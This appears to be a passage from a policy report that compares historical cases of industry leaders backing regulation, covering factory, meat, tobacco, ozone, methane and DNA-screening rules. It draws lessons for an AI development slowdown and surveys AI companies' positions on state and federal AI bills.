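It is hard to say how much the Act helped children. If mill workers had been split evenly between the two kinds of mill, 17.5% of all mill workers would have been children, and a complete move to steam would have cut this to 14% without any law. Inspectors began to enforce the Act only after a factory census in 1835, so it can hardly explain earlier changes. The Act also left out most other employers. Parliament did not regulate children's work in mines until 1842, and then much less strictly.

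The later Factory Act of 1874 even drew children into the mills for a time. It raised the minimum age from eight to ten but exempted children who had started work before 1875. Many therefore started early so they could keep working once the Act took effect.

### American meat inspection, 1891 and 1906

By 1890, three companies, Armour, Swift and Morris, slaughtered 89% of the cattle in Chicago. They shipped beef across the country in refrigerated railway cars and undersold local butchers, and critics called them the Beef Trust. They also exported pork, which Germany and several other European countries banned between 1879 and 1881 for fear of disease. American meat exports fell from $134 million in 1881 to $69 million the next year.

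*Playing the Defense* (Newman, 2024) uses the packers' letters and testimony to trace how they came to support federal inspection. Newman, a fellow of the free-market Mises Institute, regards the resulting laws as cronyism, meaning favours to special interests at the public's expense. By his account, the packers hesitated at first because asking for inspectors might look like admitting that their meat was unsafe. They changed their minds when they realised that a government stamp could reassure buyers.

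The packers still objected to inconvenient terms. A Senate bill of 1890 would have placed the inspectors at the ports and required salted meat to spend 60 days in salt. Armour's lobbyist persuaded Congress to allow inspection in Chicago and to require the inspection of salted meat only for countries that demanded it. Germany and other countries kept their bans because the law did not cover carcasses, so the packers needed another law.

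The Meat Inspection Act of 1891 required inspectors to examine animals for export before and after slaughter, and offered voluntary inspection for meat sold between states. Taxpayers paid for the inspections, and the Department of Agriculture spent most of the money at large plants, whose owners could then charge an eighth to a quarter of a cent more for each product. Several countries lifted their bans, and exports recovered from $59 million in 1889 to $114 million in 1900.

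Libecap (1991), in *The Rise of the Chicago Packers and the Origins of Meat Inspection*, links the Act to the Sherman Act of 1890, the main American law against monopolies. He argues that both laws partly reflected fear of the Chicago packers among the farmers who sold them livestock and the local slaughterhouses they were displacing. In a passage quoted in Mises Wiki's *Meat packing*, he finds no evidence of a major health problem from beef at the time. His account is compatible with Newman's, since the packers could have sought government certification because their rivals were calling Chicago meat diseased.

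Certification cost packers money because they lost the value of any animal that inspectors condemned, while an uninspected competitor could sell a similar animal. Some of the Chicago packers secretly sold condemned meat until Congress introduced penalties in 1895. The large companies therefore had a reason to want inspection for everyone. Like the hypothetical company in the last section that accepts a cost alone, they could recover part of their loss if the government imposed the same cost on their rivals.

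In 1906, Upton Sinclair's novel *The Jungle* described filthy conditions in Chicago's meatpacking plants, and meat sales sank. Senator Albert Beveridge wrote a bill that required strict inspection of all meat sold abroad or between states, let the Department of Agriculture set sanitary standards, and made the packers pay for the inspectors. The packers fought the bill in the House of Representatives. Thomas Wilson, speaking for the packers, told a committee that he had no objection to any number of inspectors "provided we do not have to pay for them". He also complained that small firms had no losses from condemned animals, which gave them "a tremendous advantage".

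The final law kept mandatory inspection and sanitary standards but made taxpayers pay for inspection, as the packers had wanted. Armour then said that nobody in the country would support the law more heartily. But by Newman's own account, the big packers approved of the law only after changing it, and they never lobbied for a government-enforced cartel.

The sanitary standards cost small packers more than large ones. The large plants were already modern, but a small packer might have to rebuild. Small packers also needed separate machinery for products such as pure lard and lard compounds. When the department thought a plant was too small to justify an inspector, it could make the owner stop selling across state lines. Newman reports that the number of interstate meat packers fell from 923 in 1906 to 300 in 1910.

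That figure may be misleading, because he also writes that the department increased the number of plants it inspected. A packer that gave up interstate trade also had not necessarily closed. Congress had based the law on its power over interstate and foreign trade, which courts then read more narrowly than they do today, so a plant that sold all its meat within one state needed no federal inspector. Congress did not require the states to inspect such plants at least as strictly as federal inspectors would until 1967.

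This gap let small firms avoid the rules, which a company selling nationwide could not do. But for six decades, the customers of local plants had only whatever protection their state offered.

The large packers prospered after 1906. Armour's profits rose from 6% of its net worth that year to over 9% in 1910. The Chicago packers' share of federally inspected slaughter rose from 60% in 1908 to 69% in 1919, though the First World War had greatly increased demand for their meat by then. Any advantage the law gave them did not keep their share from falling to 58% by 1929, as refrigerated trucks moved slaughtering closer to the farms and grocery chains bought directly from small packers.

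Consumers probably got better meat at a higher price. The industry estimated that the law added three to five cents a pound, about a quarter of the total price, though it had an interest in blaming high prices on inspectors. Newman concedes that federal regulation improved meat quality, but thinks better refrigeration would have reduced the danger anyway. Several historians he cites, including Alan Olmstead and Paul Rhode, believe the 1906 law served the public.

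Of the four explanations for a company's support, heading off something worse best fits the packers' support for the 1906 law. Once they could not avoid a law, they also tried to burden their rivals with it. The 1891 Act, by contrast, gave them something they wanted, a certificate that would reopen foreign markets.

### The ban on broadcast cigarette advertising

In the 1960s, six companies sold more than 99% of American cigarettes. They rarely competed on price. Doron's *How Smoking Increased When TV Advertising of Cigarettes Was Banned* reports that they earned about one and a half cents a pack, so a one-cent price cut would have cost them two thirds of their profit. They competed through advertising instead, mostly to persuade smokers to switch brands. Their average yearly advertising spending rose by half, or more than $60 million, from 1956–63 to 1964–71.

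In 1967 the Federal Communications Commission applied its Fairness Doctrine to cigarettes. The doctrine required stations that broadcast one side of a controversy to broadcast the other too, so stations that ran cigarette commercials had to give free airtime to messages against smoking. From 1968 to 1970, this airtime was worth an estimated $50 million a year, and cigarette consumption per person fell by an average of 2.6% a year. The average fall over all seven years from 1964 was 1.6% a year, which implies a fall of less than 1% a year before the messages began.

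In July 1969 Joseph Cullman, speaking for the cigarette industry, told the Senate that the companies would stop all broadcast advertising by September 1970, or sooner if the broadcasters agreed to cancel existing contracts at the same time. His one condition was that Congress exempt the companies from antitrust law, because an agreement among competitors to stop advertising might count as illegal collusion. The companies rejected the broadcasters' proposal to phase out the commercials over four years.

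A company that withdrew alone would have lost customers to the other five without getting rid of the free messages, since stations had to carry them as long as anyone advertised cigarettes. Only a joint withdrawal offered both benefits, and Congress imposed one by law. According to EBSCO's *Cigarette advertising ban*, President Nixon signed the law in April 1970, and the government delayed the ban until 2 January 1971 to accommodate certain televised events.

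As early as 1968, the brokerage Smith, Barney estimated that an advertising ban would have raised that year's earnings per share by about 25% at R. J. Reynolds and by more than 60% at Liggett and Myers and at Lorillard. It expected every company to save money on advertising that mostly moved smokers from one brand to another. It did not expect the ban to favour the biggest company, since Reynolds was far larger than the other two but had the smallest estimated percentage gain.

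The evidence from actual share prices is less clear. Lamdin (1999), in *Event Studies of Regulation and New Results*, examined the ban's effect on the companies' market value and got results that conflicted with those of an earlier study. As with the cotton-dust rule, the result can depend on the method.

The savings may not have lasted either. Doron reports that the industry spent $80 million less on advertising in 1971 than in 1970, and that its spending over the next five years stayed well below the average for 1964 to 1971. But *The Impact of Advertising Regulation on Industry* (Qi, 2011) finds that spending passed its old level within five years. Doron and Qi may be measuring spending differently, for example with or without adjusting for inflation.

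Qi modeled how cigarette companies adjust their advertising in response to one another over time. The published version, *The impact of advertising regulation on industry*, attributes 74% of the later increase in spending to these interactions and 26% to learning. According to EBSCO, the companies moved their marketing to print and to sponsoring events such as motor races. If AI companies' research compute were limited, they might likewise compete harder for researchers and training data.

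Doron argues that the ban also protected the six companies from newcomers, who could hardly launch a national brand without television. *Effects of a Television and Radio Advertising Ban* (1986) partly supports this. After the ban, smokers were more loyal to their usual brands, which would make it harder for a new one to win them over. But they also became more sensitive to price, so a cheap newcomer might have had a better chance. The six companies already had almost the whole market, so protection from newcomers could only preserve their position.

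Doron's title claims that the ban increased smoking, which is doubtful. He notes that total cigarette sales rose by an average of 2.5% a year in the five years after the ban, but his figures for the earlier decline are per person. If the number of people old enough to smoke grew by 1.5% a year, for instance, sales per person rose by only about 1% a year. Low-tar cigarettes also contributed to the rise. Their market share grew from under 1% in the late 1960s to about 16% in 1976, and people smoked more of them to get the same amount of nicotine.

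Ending the free anti-smoking messages probably harmed public health. *Compromise or Capitulation?* (Glantz, Barnes and Eubanks, 2009), a critique of American tobacco laws, calls the ban on cigarette commercials a strategic error by the health advocates who supported it, because the messages had influenced smokers more than the commercials had.

Economists disagree about whether tobacco advertising bans in general reduce smoking. Saffer and Chaloupka (1999), in *Tobacco Advertising*, predicted that a European tobacco advertising directive would reduce consumption by about 6.9%. *Cigarette Demand, Structural Change, and Advertising Bans* found no such effect in international data from 1970 to 1995. It notes that causation may run the other way, because the fall in the number of smokers made strong restrictions politically easier to pass.

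*The Effect Of The 1971 Advertising Ban On Behavior* (1999) found that cigarette advertising in the United States had no significant effect on demand before or after the ban, but had stimulated competition before it. On this evidence, the ban let the companies compete less without losing customers. Tremblay and Tremblay, in *Re-interpreting the effect of an advertising ban on cigarette smoking*, argue that weaker competition also benefits health, because it raises the price of cigarettes and people buy fewer of them. The weaker competition that made the ban profitable might therefore also have saved some lives.

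The companies' behaviour fits the explanation that they were in a race none of them could quit on its own, though this race endangered only their profits. They offered to accept the same rule at the same time, and they needed the government's help to do it. The desire to burden rivals explains their behaviour much less well, since all six companies stood to gain.

### Philip Morris and the tobacco law of 2009

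In 1996 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) claimed authority over cigarettes. Philip Morris and four other manufacturers sued, and in March 2000 the Supreme Court ruled that the FDA had no such power. Soon afterward, Philip Morris began asking Congress to give the agency that authority, but its main competitors remained opposed.

In 1998, while the lawsuit was still under way, company lawyer Mark Berlind had already recommended supporting regulation as a way to preserve the principle that adults may choose to smoke, according to Landman, who writes for the advocacy site PRWatch.

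Historians know such details because a settlement with 46 states forced the tobacco companies to publish their internal papers. McDaniel and Malone analysed about 3,000 of these documents in *Understanding Philip Morris's pursuit of US government regulation of tobacco*. They conclude that the company supported regulation mainly to repair its reputation, which was hurting its share price, political influence and staff morale. In a company poll from March 2001, the share of adults with an unfavourable view of Philip Morris fell from 50% to 35% when they were told that it supported FDA regulation. The poll probably overstates the effect on the public, because respondents were told a single favourable fact, but it shows what the company hoped to gain.

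The papers give other motives. Executives thought some regulation was inevitable and expected milder terms from the Republican Congress of 2001 than from a later Democratic one. They also wanted a better position in court. In the Justice Department's racketeering suit against the industry, the company later cited its support for regulation as proof that it had changed.

In public, Philip Morris said it supported regulation because it wanted predictability and clear rules. It had tested possible explanations on 12 focus groups, whose members found business reasons more believable than moral ones. The company may have valued predictability, but it stressed this motive partly because people would believe it. A company's public explanation for wanting regulation is therefore weak evidence of its actual reasons, even when it sounds frank.

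Philip Morris insisted on keeping a clause in a 1965 law that stopped states from requiring their own warning labels. Courts had also read the clause as blocking some claims for damages. When a senator's staff drafted a bill without it, the company's chief lobbyist told them Philip Morris would do everything in its power to kill the bill. The company also wanted to keep words such as "light" on its packets, although the National Cancer Institute had reported in 2001 that light cigarettes did not reduce health risks.

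The company was also careful about appearances. In 2001 it helped promote two bills while publicly denying that it backed one of them. It called competitors who opposed the bills obstructionists, but privately welcomed their opposition. One of its lawyers told a member of Congress that "it's actually a good thing for the other companies to be opposed," because the bill would then not look pro-tobacco. Opposition from rivals can make a company's support look more public-spirited than it is.

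Neither bill passed. In 2004 Philip Morris endorsed a different bill, which the main health charities also supported. A similar law passed in June 2009, with terms that were in some ways much stricter than those the company had sought.

| | What Philip Morris wanted in 2001 | The law of 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| Health warnings | Text only, on 25% of the packet | Pictures, on 50% of the front and back |
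| Nicotine | FDA may not eliminate it | FDA may reduce it, but not to zero |
| Advertising | Limits on what children see, few on what adults see | FDA may restrict it, and states may add their own limits |

The FDA also gained the power to make companies remove harmful ingredients. The law banned flavours such as strawberry and chocolate but allowed menthol, and it made the tobacco companies pay the agency's costs.

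The most important provision for competition treated existing products differently from new ones. As Glantz and colleagues explain, a new tobacco product now needs the FDA's approval, but anything on the market by 15 February 2007 does not. Some products that companies introduced within 21 months of the law taking effect did not need it either. Philip Morris had about half of the American market at the time, and Reynolds American, its nearest competitor, a little over a quarter.

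The exemption also covered the competitors' existing brands, so the law did not make them more expensive to sell. But a company in second place needs new products and advertising to win customers from the leader, and the law restricted both. Glantz and colleagues write that even a perfect law would have helped Philip Morris, because it would tend to preserve the existing market. Critics of an AI freeze worry that it would have the same effect.

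The law therefore plausibly burdens rivals, and this may have been part of its appeal. But the motives McDaniel and Malone found in Philip Morris's documents mostly concern the company's image, lawsuits and the threat of a harsher law. Most of the relevant documents date from 2000 and 2001. When McDaniel and Malone searched the archive, it held only 115 of the company's documents from 2003 and none from 2004, so they could not establish why Philip Morris accepted stricter terms in the later bill.

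Some of the benefits to the public came slowly. *Support for pictorial health warning labels on cigarette packages* recounts that the FDA proposed nine picture warnings in 2011, cigarette companies sued, and an appeals court struck the warnings down the next year. The agency issued a new set in 2020, but further lawsuits were still delaying it at the end of 2022, more than 13 years after Congress passed the law.

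## Past cases: ozone, methane and DNA synthesis

Some industries create hazards for people who never dealt with the companies involved, whereas bad meat mainly harms the people who eat it. Hazards of this kind are also the main worry about advanced AI. These industries include makers of gases that damage the ozone layer, oil and gas producers whose wells leak methane, and companies that make DNA to order. In all three, leading firms have supported industry-wide limits.

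### DuPont and the ozone layer

Manufacturers once used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators, air conditioners, aerosol sprays and foam. In 1974 two chemists suggested that these gases drift into the upper atmosphere and release chlorine, which destroys ozone. The ozone layer blocks much of the sun's ultraviolet light, so a thinner layer would mean more skin cancer.

DuPont, an American chemical company, had about half of the US market for CFCs and about a quarter of the world market. But CFCs made up only about 2% of its sales (Smith 1998, *Ethics of Du Pont's CFC Strategy 1975–1995*), so it could afford to give them up. In the mid-1970s DuPont promised to stop making CFCs if credible evidence showed they endangered health. Meanwhile it asked legislators to wait for more research.

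In 1978 the United States banned CFCs in most aerosol sprays, while European companies could still sell them for that use. Maxwell and Briscoe (1997), in *There's Money in the Air*, report that American manufacturers lost an estimated 20% of the world market as a result. The ban also left them with idle factories and low profits. When the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed wider limits in 1980, DuPont led the opposition and argued that any further rules should be international.

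The pressure then eased. New scientific reports lowered the estimate of expected ozone loss to 2–4%, the Reagan administration had little interest in new rules, and DuPont stopped its research on substitutes. The pressure returned in 1985, when British scientists reported a large seasonal hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica.

In 1986 two DuPont scientists calculated that continued growth in CFC production would significantly reduce ozone in almost every scenario they tested. EPA officials said that only an immediate 85% cut would stop chlorine from building up. One of the two scientists and the head of the industry's lobbying group concluded that strict American rules were inevitable unless the industry acted.

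That September, DuPont called for a limit on worldwide emissions and supported a treaty to impose one. The company said that current emissions posed no immediate danger, but that all the models predicted significant ozone loss if emissions grew to three to five times their current level. It also mentioned the trade and fairness problems that limits would raise.

The science gave DuPont a reason to accept some limit, but the fear of a second American ban better explains why it wanted an international limit and why it asked for so little. DuPont resembled a company that cannot leave a race unless its rivals leave too, except that it feared its own government would force it to leave before them.

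The Montreal Protocol of September 1987 required countries to halve their CFC production and consumption by the end of the century, which was more than DuPont had proposed. Ted Parson, who wrote a history of the ozone negotiations, told Grist (2011) that American companies had "screamed bloody murder" because they had agreed to a freeze at most. DuPont still preferred the treaty to stricter rules at home. According to Maxwell and Briscoe, its support also depended on assurances that the treaty would not give European producers an advantage.

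Parson's account is more convincing than Smith's, which says that DuPont lobbied for faster cuts during the negotiations. The testimony Smith quotes comes from a 1990 hearing and describes DuPont's position about a year earlier.

In early 1988 DuPont still told senators that the evidence did not justify drastic cuts in CFCs. In March, an international scientific panel reported that ozone had already declined over the northern hemisphere. Less than a week later, DuPont decided to phase out CFCs. The Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers* reported that the company now considered the treaty's 50% cut too weak. DuPont was still making CFCs in 1995, though it had cut production for sale by 75% since 1986.

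### Whether DuPont had a substitute ready

A popular explanation is that DuPont supported the treaty because it had secretly developed a substitute and wanted the law to create a market for it. DuPont did have a financial incentive to support the treaty. Maxwell and Briscoe report that DuPont expected substitutes to sell for five to ten times the price of the main CFCs, so few customers would switch while CFCs remained available. Large companies with strong research departments would also have fewer competitors in the new market. DuPont could therefore expect to earn more even though it would sell smaller quantities.

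Customers could also afford the higher price. If a $500 refrigerator contained $2 worth of CFCs, a substitute that cost ten times as much would add $18 to the refrigerator's price, or less than 4%.

Parson rejects the story that DuPont had made a secret breakthrough. He says that when the EPA asked DuPont about alternatives in 1986, the company repeated what it had said in 1979 because it had done no research since. The important advances came after early 1988. He traces the story to a 1993 article based on interviews with executives at ICI, a British competitor. His description fits an article Maxwell co-wrote. By 1997, Maxwell and Briscoe were describing DuPont's progress on substitutes before the treaty as limited, and wrote only that European producers had suspected a breakthrough.

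The patent record supports Parson. Dugoua (2023), in *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements*, counted American patents and scientific articles that mentioned 14 possible substitutes. Before 1987 there were few of either, and the numbers were not rising. Using similar industrial chemicals unrelated to ozone as a baseline, Dugoua found that the treaty increased patents by about 400% and articles by about 500%. A second method gave smaller increases, of 135% and 180%. The number of patents rose gradually after governments signed the treaty, whereas companies that had been hiding finished inventions would probably have filed a burst of patents right away.

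A company can prefer a rule that moves competition to where it is strongest, even without a secret product. DuPont could have expected to win the race to develop substitutes, which had barely begun. Falkner (2005), in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, reports that DuPont had spent about $70 million on substitutes in the late 1970s, which gave it a head start over smaller producers. Smith's figure of $3–4 million a year is far lower, so the size of that head start is uncertain. After the treaty, DuPont raised its spending to more than $30 million in 1988 and $45 million in 1989.

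Large producers gained, and small ones, especially in developing countries, lost. But DuPont gained less than it had hoped. Electronics companies began cleaning circuit boards with water-based solutions instead of waiting for a new chemical. Congress taxed CFCs to capture some of the extra profit from their scarcity and set an end date for one of the main substitutes, which also damaged ozone somewhat.

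Another group of substitutes, hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), doesn't deplete the ozone layer but does warm the climate. Countries agreed in 2016 to phase HFCs down, and the Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026) reports that their production and use peaked in 2023. DuPont also supported the phase-down. In MIT Sloan Management Review's *Why It Pays to Become a Rule Maker*, one of its managers said that the industry makes its money at the beginning and end of a product's life.

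### How the ozone treaty treated followers

A treaty that bound only the countries with large chemical industries would have left other countries free to expand theirs. The Montreal Protocol dealt with this problem in three ways.

First, it gave developing countries more time. The original text, printed in East Germany's law gazette, the Gesetzblatt der DDR (1989), let a developing country delay the cuts by ten years if it used less than 0.3 kilograms of the controlled substances per person. The delay was tolerable because industrialised countries used more than 80% of all CFCs and the damage depends on the total amount released. If rich countries halved their use from 80 units to 40 while poor ones doubled theirs from 20 to 40, the total would still fall from 100 to 80.

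Second, in 1990 the industrialised countries agreed to set up a fund to help developing countries pay for the change. Developing countries had also wanted guaranteed access to the new technology, but the treaty did not force DuPont or its competitors to license their inventions. The fund received a record $965 million for 2024–2026, according to KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026).

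Third, members restricted trade in CFCs with countries outside the treaty and threatened to stop importing products made with CFCs from them. A country that stayed out to protect its refrigerator industry could therefore lose that industry's export markets. Members could exempt outsiders that followed the same limits, so the restrictions penalized countries for ignoring the limits rather than for not signing.

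Economic models predict that countries will sign treaties to cut pollution only when the cuts are cheap. Dugoua argues that the first CFC cuts led companies to develop better substitutes, which made the next cuts cheaper. In 1990 countries agreed to phase out CFCs by 2000.

Every country has since joined, and KT Press reports that the treaty has eliminated 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances. According to the WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*, scientists expect the ozone layer to return to its 1980 condition by around 2066 over Antarctica and by 2040 over most of the world.

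### Methane from oil and gas wells

Methane is the main component of natural gas, and over 20 years a tonne of it warms the climate about 80 times as much as a tonne of carbon dioxide. Methane escapes from faulty valves, tanks and pipes. A company can find leaks with an infrared camera and repair many of them with ordinary equipment, so nobody has to invent a substitute.

American methane policy has changed with almost every election. In 2016 the EPA under President Obama set the first federal methane limits for new and modified oil and gas sites, and required companies to search new well sites for leaks twice a year. In 2020 the Trump administration repealed the methane limits. It also exempted wells from leak surveys if they produced the equivalent of 15 barrels of oil a day or less. Congress restored the methane limits in 2021, and in 2024 the Biden administration extended them to existing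 wells through plans that each state must write.

When the Trump administration planned to repeal methane rules, BP, Shell and ExxonMobil asked the government to keep regulating methane, while many smaller producers wanted the rules gone. The large companies sell gas as a cleaner alternative to coal. That claim fails if too much gas escapes on the way to the customer, and buyers usually cannot tell whose gas leaked. A careful producer therefore has a reason to want its careless competitors regulated, even if the rules raise its own costs at least as much as theirs.

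Costs probably mattered too. Suppose a leak survey costs $600 and the law requires four a year, so surveying each site costs $2,400 a year. Suppose also that oil sells for $60 a barrel.

| | Large well site | Small well |
|---|---|---|
| Barrels a day | 1,000 | 5 |
| Annual revenue | $21.9 million | $109,500 |
| Surveys as a share of revenue | 0.01% | 2.2% |

The survey can also pay for itself. Stopping a leak of 5,000 cubic feet a day saves about $5,500 worth of gas a year at $3 per thousand cubic feet. But an owner of many small wells has to pay for every survey, including those that find nothing.

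Exempting small wells would leave a large source of methane unregulated. Omara and colleagues estimated in 2022 that wells below the 15-barrel line supplied only about 6% of American oil and gas but caused roughly half of the methane emissions from well sites. The 2024 rule therefore covered them, but based the duties on the equipment at each site. At a single small well, workers only have to look, listen and smell for leaks every three months, while larger sites also need surveys with cameras or similar instruments. Equipment is a better basis for these duties than company size, because complicated equipment has more places to leak.

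Congress had also created a charge on methane in 2022. The law set it at $900 a tonne for 2024, rising to $1,500 for 2026, and applied it only to facilities that reported more than 25,000 tonnes of greenhouse gas emissions a year. In 2025 a new Congress cancelled the rules for collecting the charge, then postponed the charge until 2034. The EPA gave states until January 2027 to submit their plans for existing wells, so most older wells entered 2026 without a federal methane limit in force.

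Support from three of the world's largest oil companies was therefore not enough to protect the rule. Companies that had already invested in finding leaks could keep the savings, but they had no assurance that their competitors would have to do the same.

### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Researchers can order DNA from companies that make it to a sequence the customer specifies. Most orders are for harmless purposes such as developing medicines. A few sequences could help someone make a dangerous virus or toxin, so careful suppliers compare each order with a database of such sequences and check who the customer is.

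In 2009 leading suppliers founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members promise to follow a common screening procedure. The consortium has long estimated that its members account for about 80% of the world's gene synthesis capacity. This figure doesn't measure their share of orders or customers. It is also a poor measure of how much safety screening provides, since any supplier that doesn't screen leaves a gap however careful the others are.

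Members pay for screening themselves. Software does the first comparison cheaply, but a specialist has to examine the orders it flags, and customers have to wait. Suppose a large supplier receives 10,000 orders a month, the software flags 1% of them, and each takes an hour of a specialist's time at $100. The specialist's work then costs $10,000 a month, or $1 per order. A small supplier with 200 orders a month would have only two to examine, but if it had to employ a full-time specialist for the same $10,000, it would pay $50 per order.

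A supplier that skips these checks can charge less and deliver sooner. Members that support mandatory screening would therefore gain from the rule even if it did not reduce their own costs. They might also gain because screening costs small competitors more per order. But nonprofits now offer free screening software, and small suppliers could share specialists, so a well-designed rule need not drive them out of the market.

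The United States has relied mostly on voluntary guidance, first published in 2010. A 2024 framework told researchers with federal funding to buy only from suppliers that screen. In May 2025, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days, and they missed the deadline. A Senate bill from early 2026, the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, would have the Commerce Department require suppliers to screen.

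The British government issued screening guidance in October 2024, but it is not legally binding. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act that would make screening mandatory in the EU. The European Parliament and the member states must agree to the proposal. At the beginning of 2026, the United States, Britain and the EU still had no general legal duty to screen, almost 17 years after the leading suppliers began screening voluntarily.

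### The seven cases compared

| Rule | Whom it bound | Small producers covered? | Leaders' advantage | Effect on the hazard | Effect on competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British Factory Act, 1833 | Most textile mills | Yes | Steam power was more regular and needed fewer children | Some protection for children, hard to measure | Heavier burden on water mills, which were already declining |
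| US meat inspection, 1906 | Plants selling across state lines or abroad | Only if they sold beyond their state | Modern plants, inspection at public expense | Meat quality probably improved | Hard for small interstate packers, but the leaders' share later fell |
| US ban on broadcast cigarette advertising, 1971 | All cigarette makers | Yes, but there were hardly any | All six large companies could save on advertising | Disputed, and free anti-smoking messages ended | Less rivalry at first, harder for new brands |
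| US tobacco law, 2009 | All tobacco companies | Yes | Largest market share, existing products exempt from approval | Stricter powers, but some measures came slowly | Probably preserves existing market shares |
| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | Producers and users of CFCs in member countries | Yes, with a delay in developing countries | Research capacity and a head start on substitutes | Almost complete phase-out | Large producers gained, small ones lost |
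| US methane rules, 2016–2024 | New wells, later existing ones too | Exempt from surveys in 2020, lighter duties in 2024 | Lower cost per barrel | Limited by repeals and delays | Heavier burden on small wells, no clear effect on market shares |
| DNA screening, since 2009 | Consortium members, by their own choice | Only those that join | Lower cost per order, established systems | Most capacity screened, but gaps remain | Suppliers that do not screen can charge less |

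In most of these cases, the rule cost the leaders a smaller share of their sales than it cost small producers. But the effect on the hazard ranged from almost nothing to a near-complete solution, so we can't reliably predict whether a rule will work from who gains by it. Coverage mattered more to the outcome. The Montreal Protocol eventually bound every country, whereas the early methane rules left out existing wells and the DNA consortium cannot bind non-members.

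### What AI has in common with these industries

AI development resembles the ozone case in several ways. A few companies lead a worldwide industry, and a company or country that restrains itself alone may lose business to others. Some leaders have called for common limits after new evidence of danger. Countries that don't take part can undo much of the benefit of such limits.

Harm from AI may add up differently from harm from CFCs, though. Developing countries could safely wait ten years to cut CFCs because each tonne did only a little harm. If the main danger from AI is a single system that escapes human control, one exempt developer could be enough to cause it. A ten-year delay for followers would make no sense when they are about seven months behind. For more ordinary harms, such as fraud or small cyberattacks, the total amount of use matters more, and lighter rules for small developers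 are easier to defend.

DuPont could sell its customers a new chemical at five times the price of the old one. In a slowdown, AI companies would have nothing as attractive to replace their next model, though they could keep selling the current one, and a company with unusually good safety methods might gain if a law required such methods.

The Montreal Protocol also increased research, which eventually made the rule cheap to follow. A slowdown would deliberately restrict research into more capable models, and none of the seven rules did anything like this. The Factory Act comes closest because it limited how long some mills could run, but it did not stop their owners from designing better machines. The past cases therefore provide little evidence about what happens when a government limits progress itself, including how companies use the time or how quickly they speed up afterwards.

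Verification was easier for CFCs, because scientists could measure both the gases and the ozone layer. Their measurements changed DuPont's mind within days. Nobody can measure the chance of an AI catastrophe this way. Like the ozone hole, OpenAI's accident in July 2026 made a theoretical problem visible, but it did not show how large the remaining danger is.

Trade limits would also have to work differently. Customs officers can stop a shipment of CFCs or refrigerators, but a model's weights can cross a border as a computer file. The nearest equivalent is to control the chips used to train models, which are physical goods made by few companies. A fund for followers could pay for security or safety tests, for example, but compensating developers with more computing power would defeat the purpose of a slowdown.

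DNA synthesis is closer to AI than ozone or methane because it too relies on careful suppliers to control what customers can do. It also shows how long a voluntary arrangement can last without becoming law. But screening costs DNA suppliers a small part of each sale, whereas an AI company that loses months of progress could lose its lead. AI companies are therefore likely to be less patient than DNA suppliers with competitors that do not join.

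The methane rules show another risk. Companies have less reason to adapt to a limit if they expect the next government to abolish it. A slowdown of a few months might end before the government changes, but one lasting several years would have to survive elections.

### How far seven cases can support a conclusion

These cases are well known partly because large companies supported, or came to accept, a rule that also bound them, so we cannot tell from these cases alone how often leading companies ask for regulation, or whether rules they support work better than rules they oppose. Answering these questions would require a list of industry-wide rules, including failed proposals, selected without regard to who supported them.

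Seven cases is also a small sample. Even if seven randomly chosen cases all pointed the same way, the true share that do could be as low as about 65%, at the usual 95% confidence level. The two tobacco cases involve some of the same companies, so they are not fully independent. In most of the seven, other changes happened at the same time, such as the spread of steam power or refrigerated trucks.

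The Montreal Protocol is only one case, but it is enough to disprove the claim that a rule cannot serve the public if the industry's leader expects to profit from it. It also disproves the claim that a rule must be neutral between large and small companies to serve the public.

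## What AI companies have supported and opposed

OpenAI has reversed its position on regulation faster than DuPont, which opposed limits on CFCs for about a decade before asking for one. In May 2023, Sam Altman told a Senate subcommittee that he would create an agency to license AI work above a certain level of capability. Two years later, he told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before a company releases a model would be disastrous for America's lead. By September 2026, he was publicly supporting a slowdown.

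A company gives up little by supporting regulation in general. Its positions on particular bills are better evidence of what it will accept, because bills contain definitions, deadlines and fines.

### Positions on state and federal bills

California's SB 1047, vetoed in 2024, was the first serious test of the AI industry's stated support for regulation. The bill covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and $100 million to train. It would have required their developers to write safety plans, keep the ability to shut a model down, and answer to the state's attorney general for serious harm. AI Now Institute's *Recasting regulation as a barrier to innovation* describes how large parts of the industry fought even this narrow bill after years of endorsing regulation.

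OpenAI was among the opponents, arguing in a letter that Congress, not the states, should regulate frontier AI because of national security. In 2025 it asked California's governor to treat companies as compliant with state rules if they already followed similar federal or European ones. After New York passed the RAISE Act, OpenAI welcomed it but repeated its call for a federal law. Its June 2026 federal blueprint proposed what it called "reverse federalism", which according to Khan means writing recent and pending state laws into a national framework. OpenAI came to accept state rules mostly after they had become hard to avoid.

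Anthropic did not support SB 1047 as first written. It asked legislators to drop a planned new regulator and to stop the state from suing before any harm had occurred. After they weakened the bill, Amodei wrote to the governor that its benefits probably outweighed its costs, but did not endorse it. The company did endorse SB 53, a milder bill that mostly required what Anthropic was already doing.

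In his June 2026 essay, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had helped pass SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. He did not mention that Jack Clark, one of the company's founders, had criticised an early version of RAISE in 2025 as too broad and a possible risk to smaller companies. Anthropic has backed more of these bills than its competitors, but it too has supported a rule in principle while asking for a weaker version.

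Google and Meta both opposed SB 1047, and Meta argued that it would discourage developers from publishing their models' weights. In 2025, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic signed Europe's voluntary code of practice, but Meta refused. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

Elon Musk said that California should probably pass SB 1047, although the bill would have applied to xAI. He has been less consistent about slowing down. In March 2023, he both signed the Future of Life Institute's letter asking for a six-month pause and incorporated xAI.

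### State laws and campaign money

The companies also disagree about whether a federal law should override state laws. In 2025 a Senate draft would have barred the states from regulating AI for ten years. OpenAI and Google had already asked the Trump administration for a federal override. CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency* reports that Amodei publicly opposed the ban and asked for a national transparency standard. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

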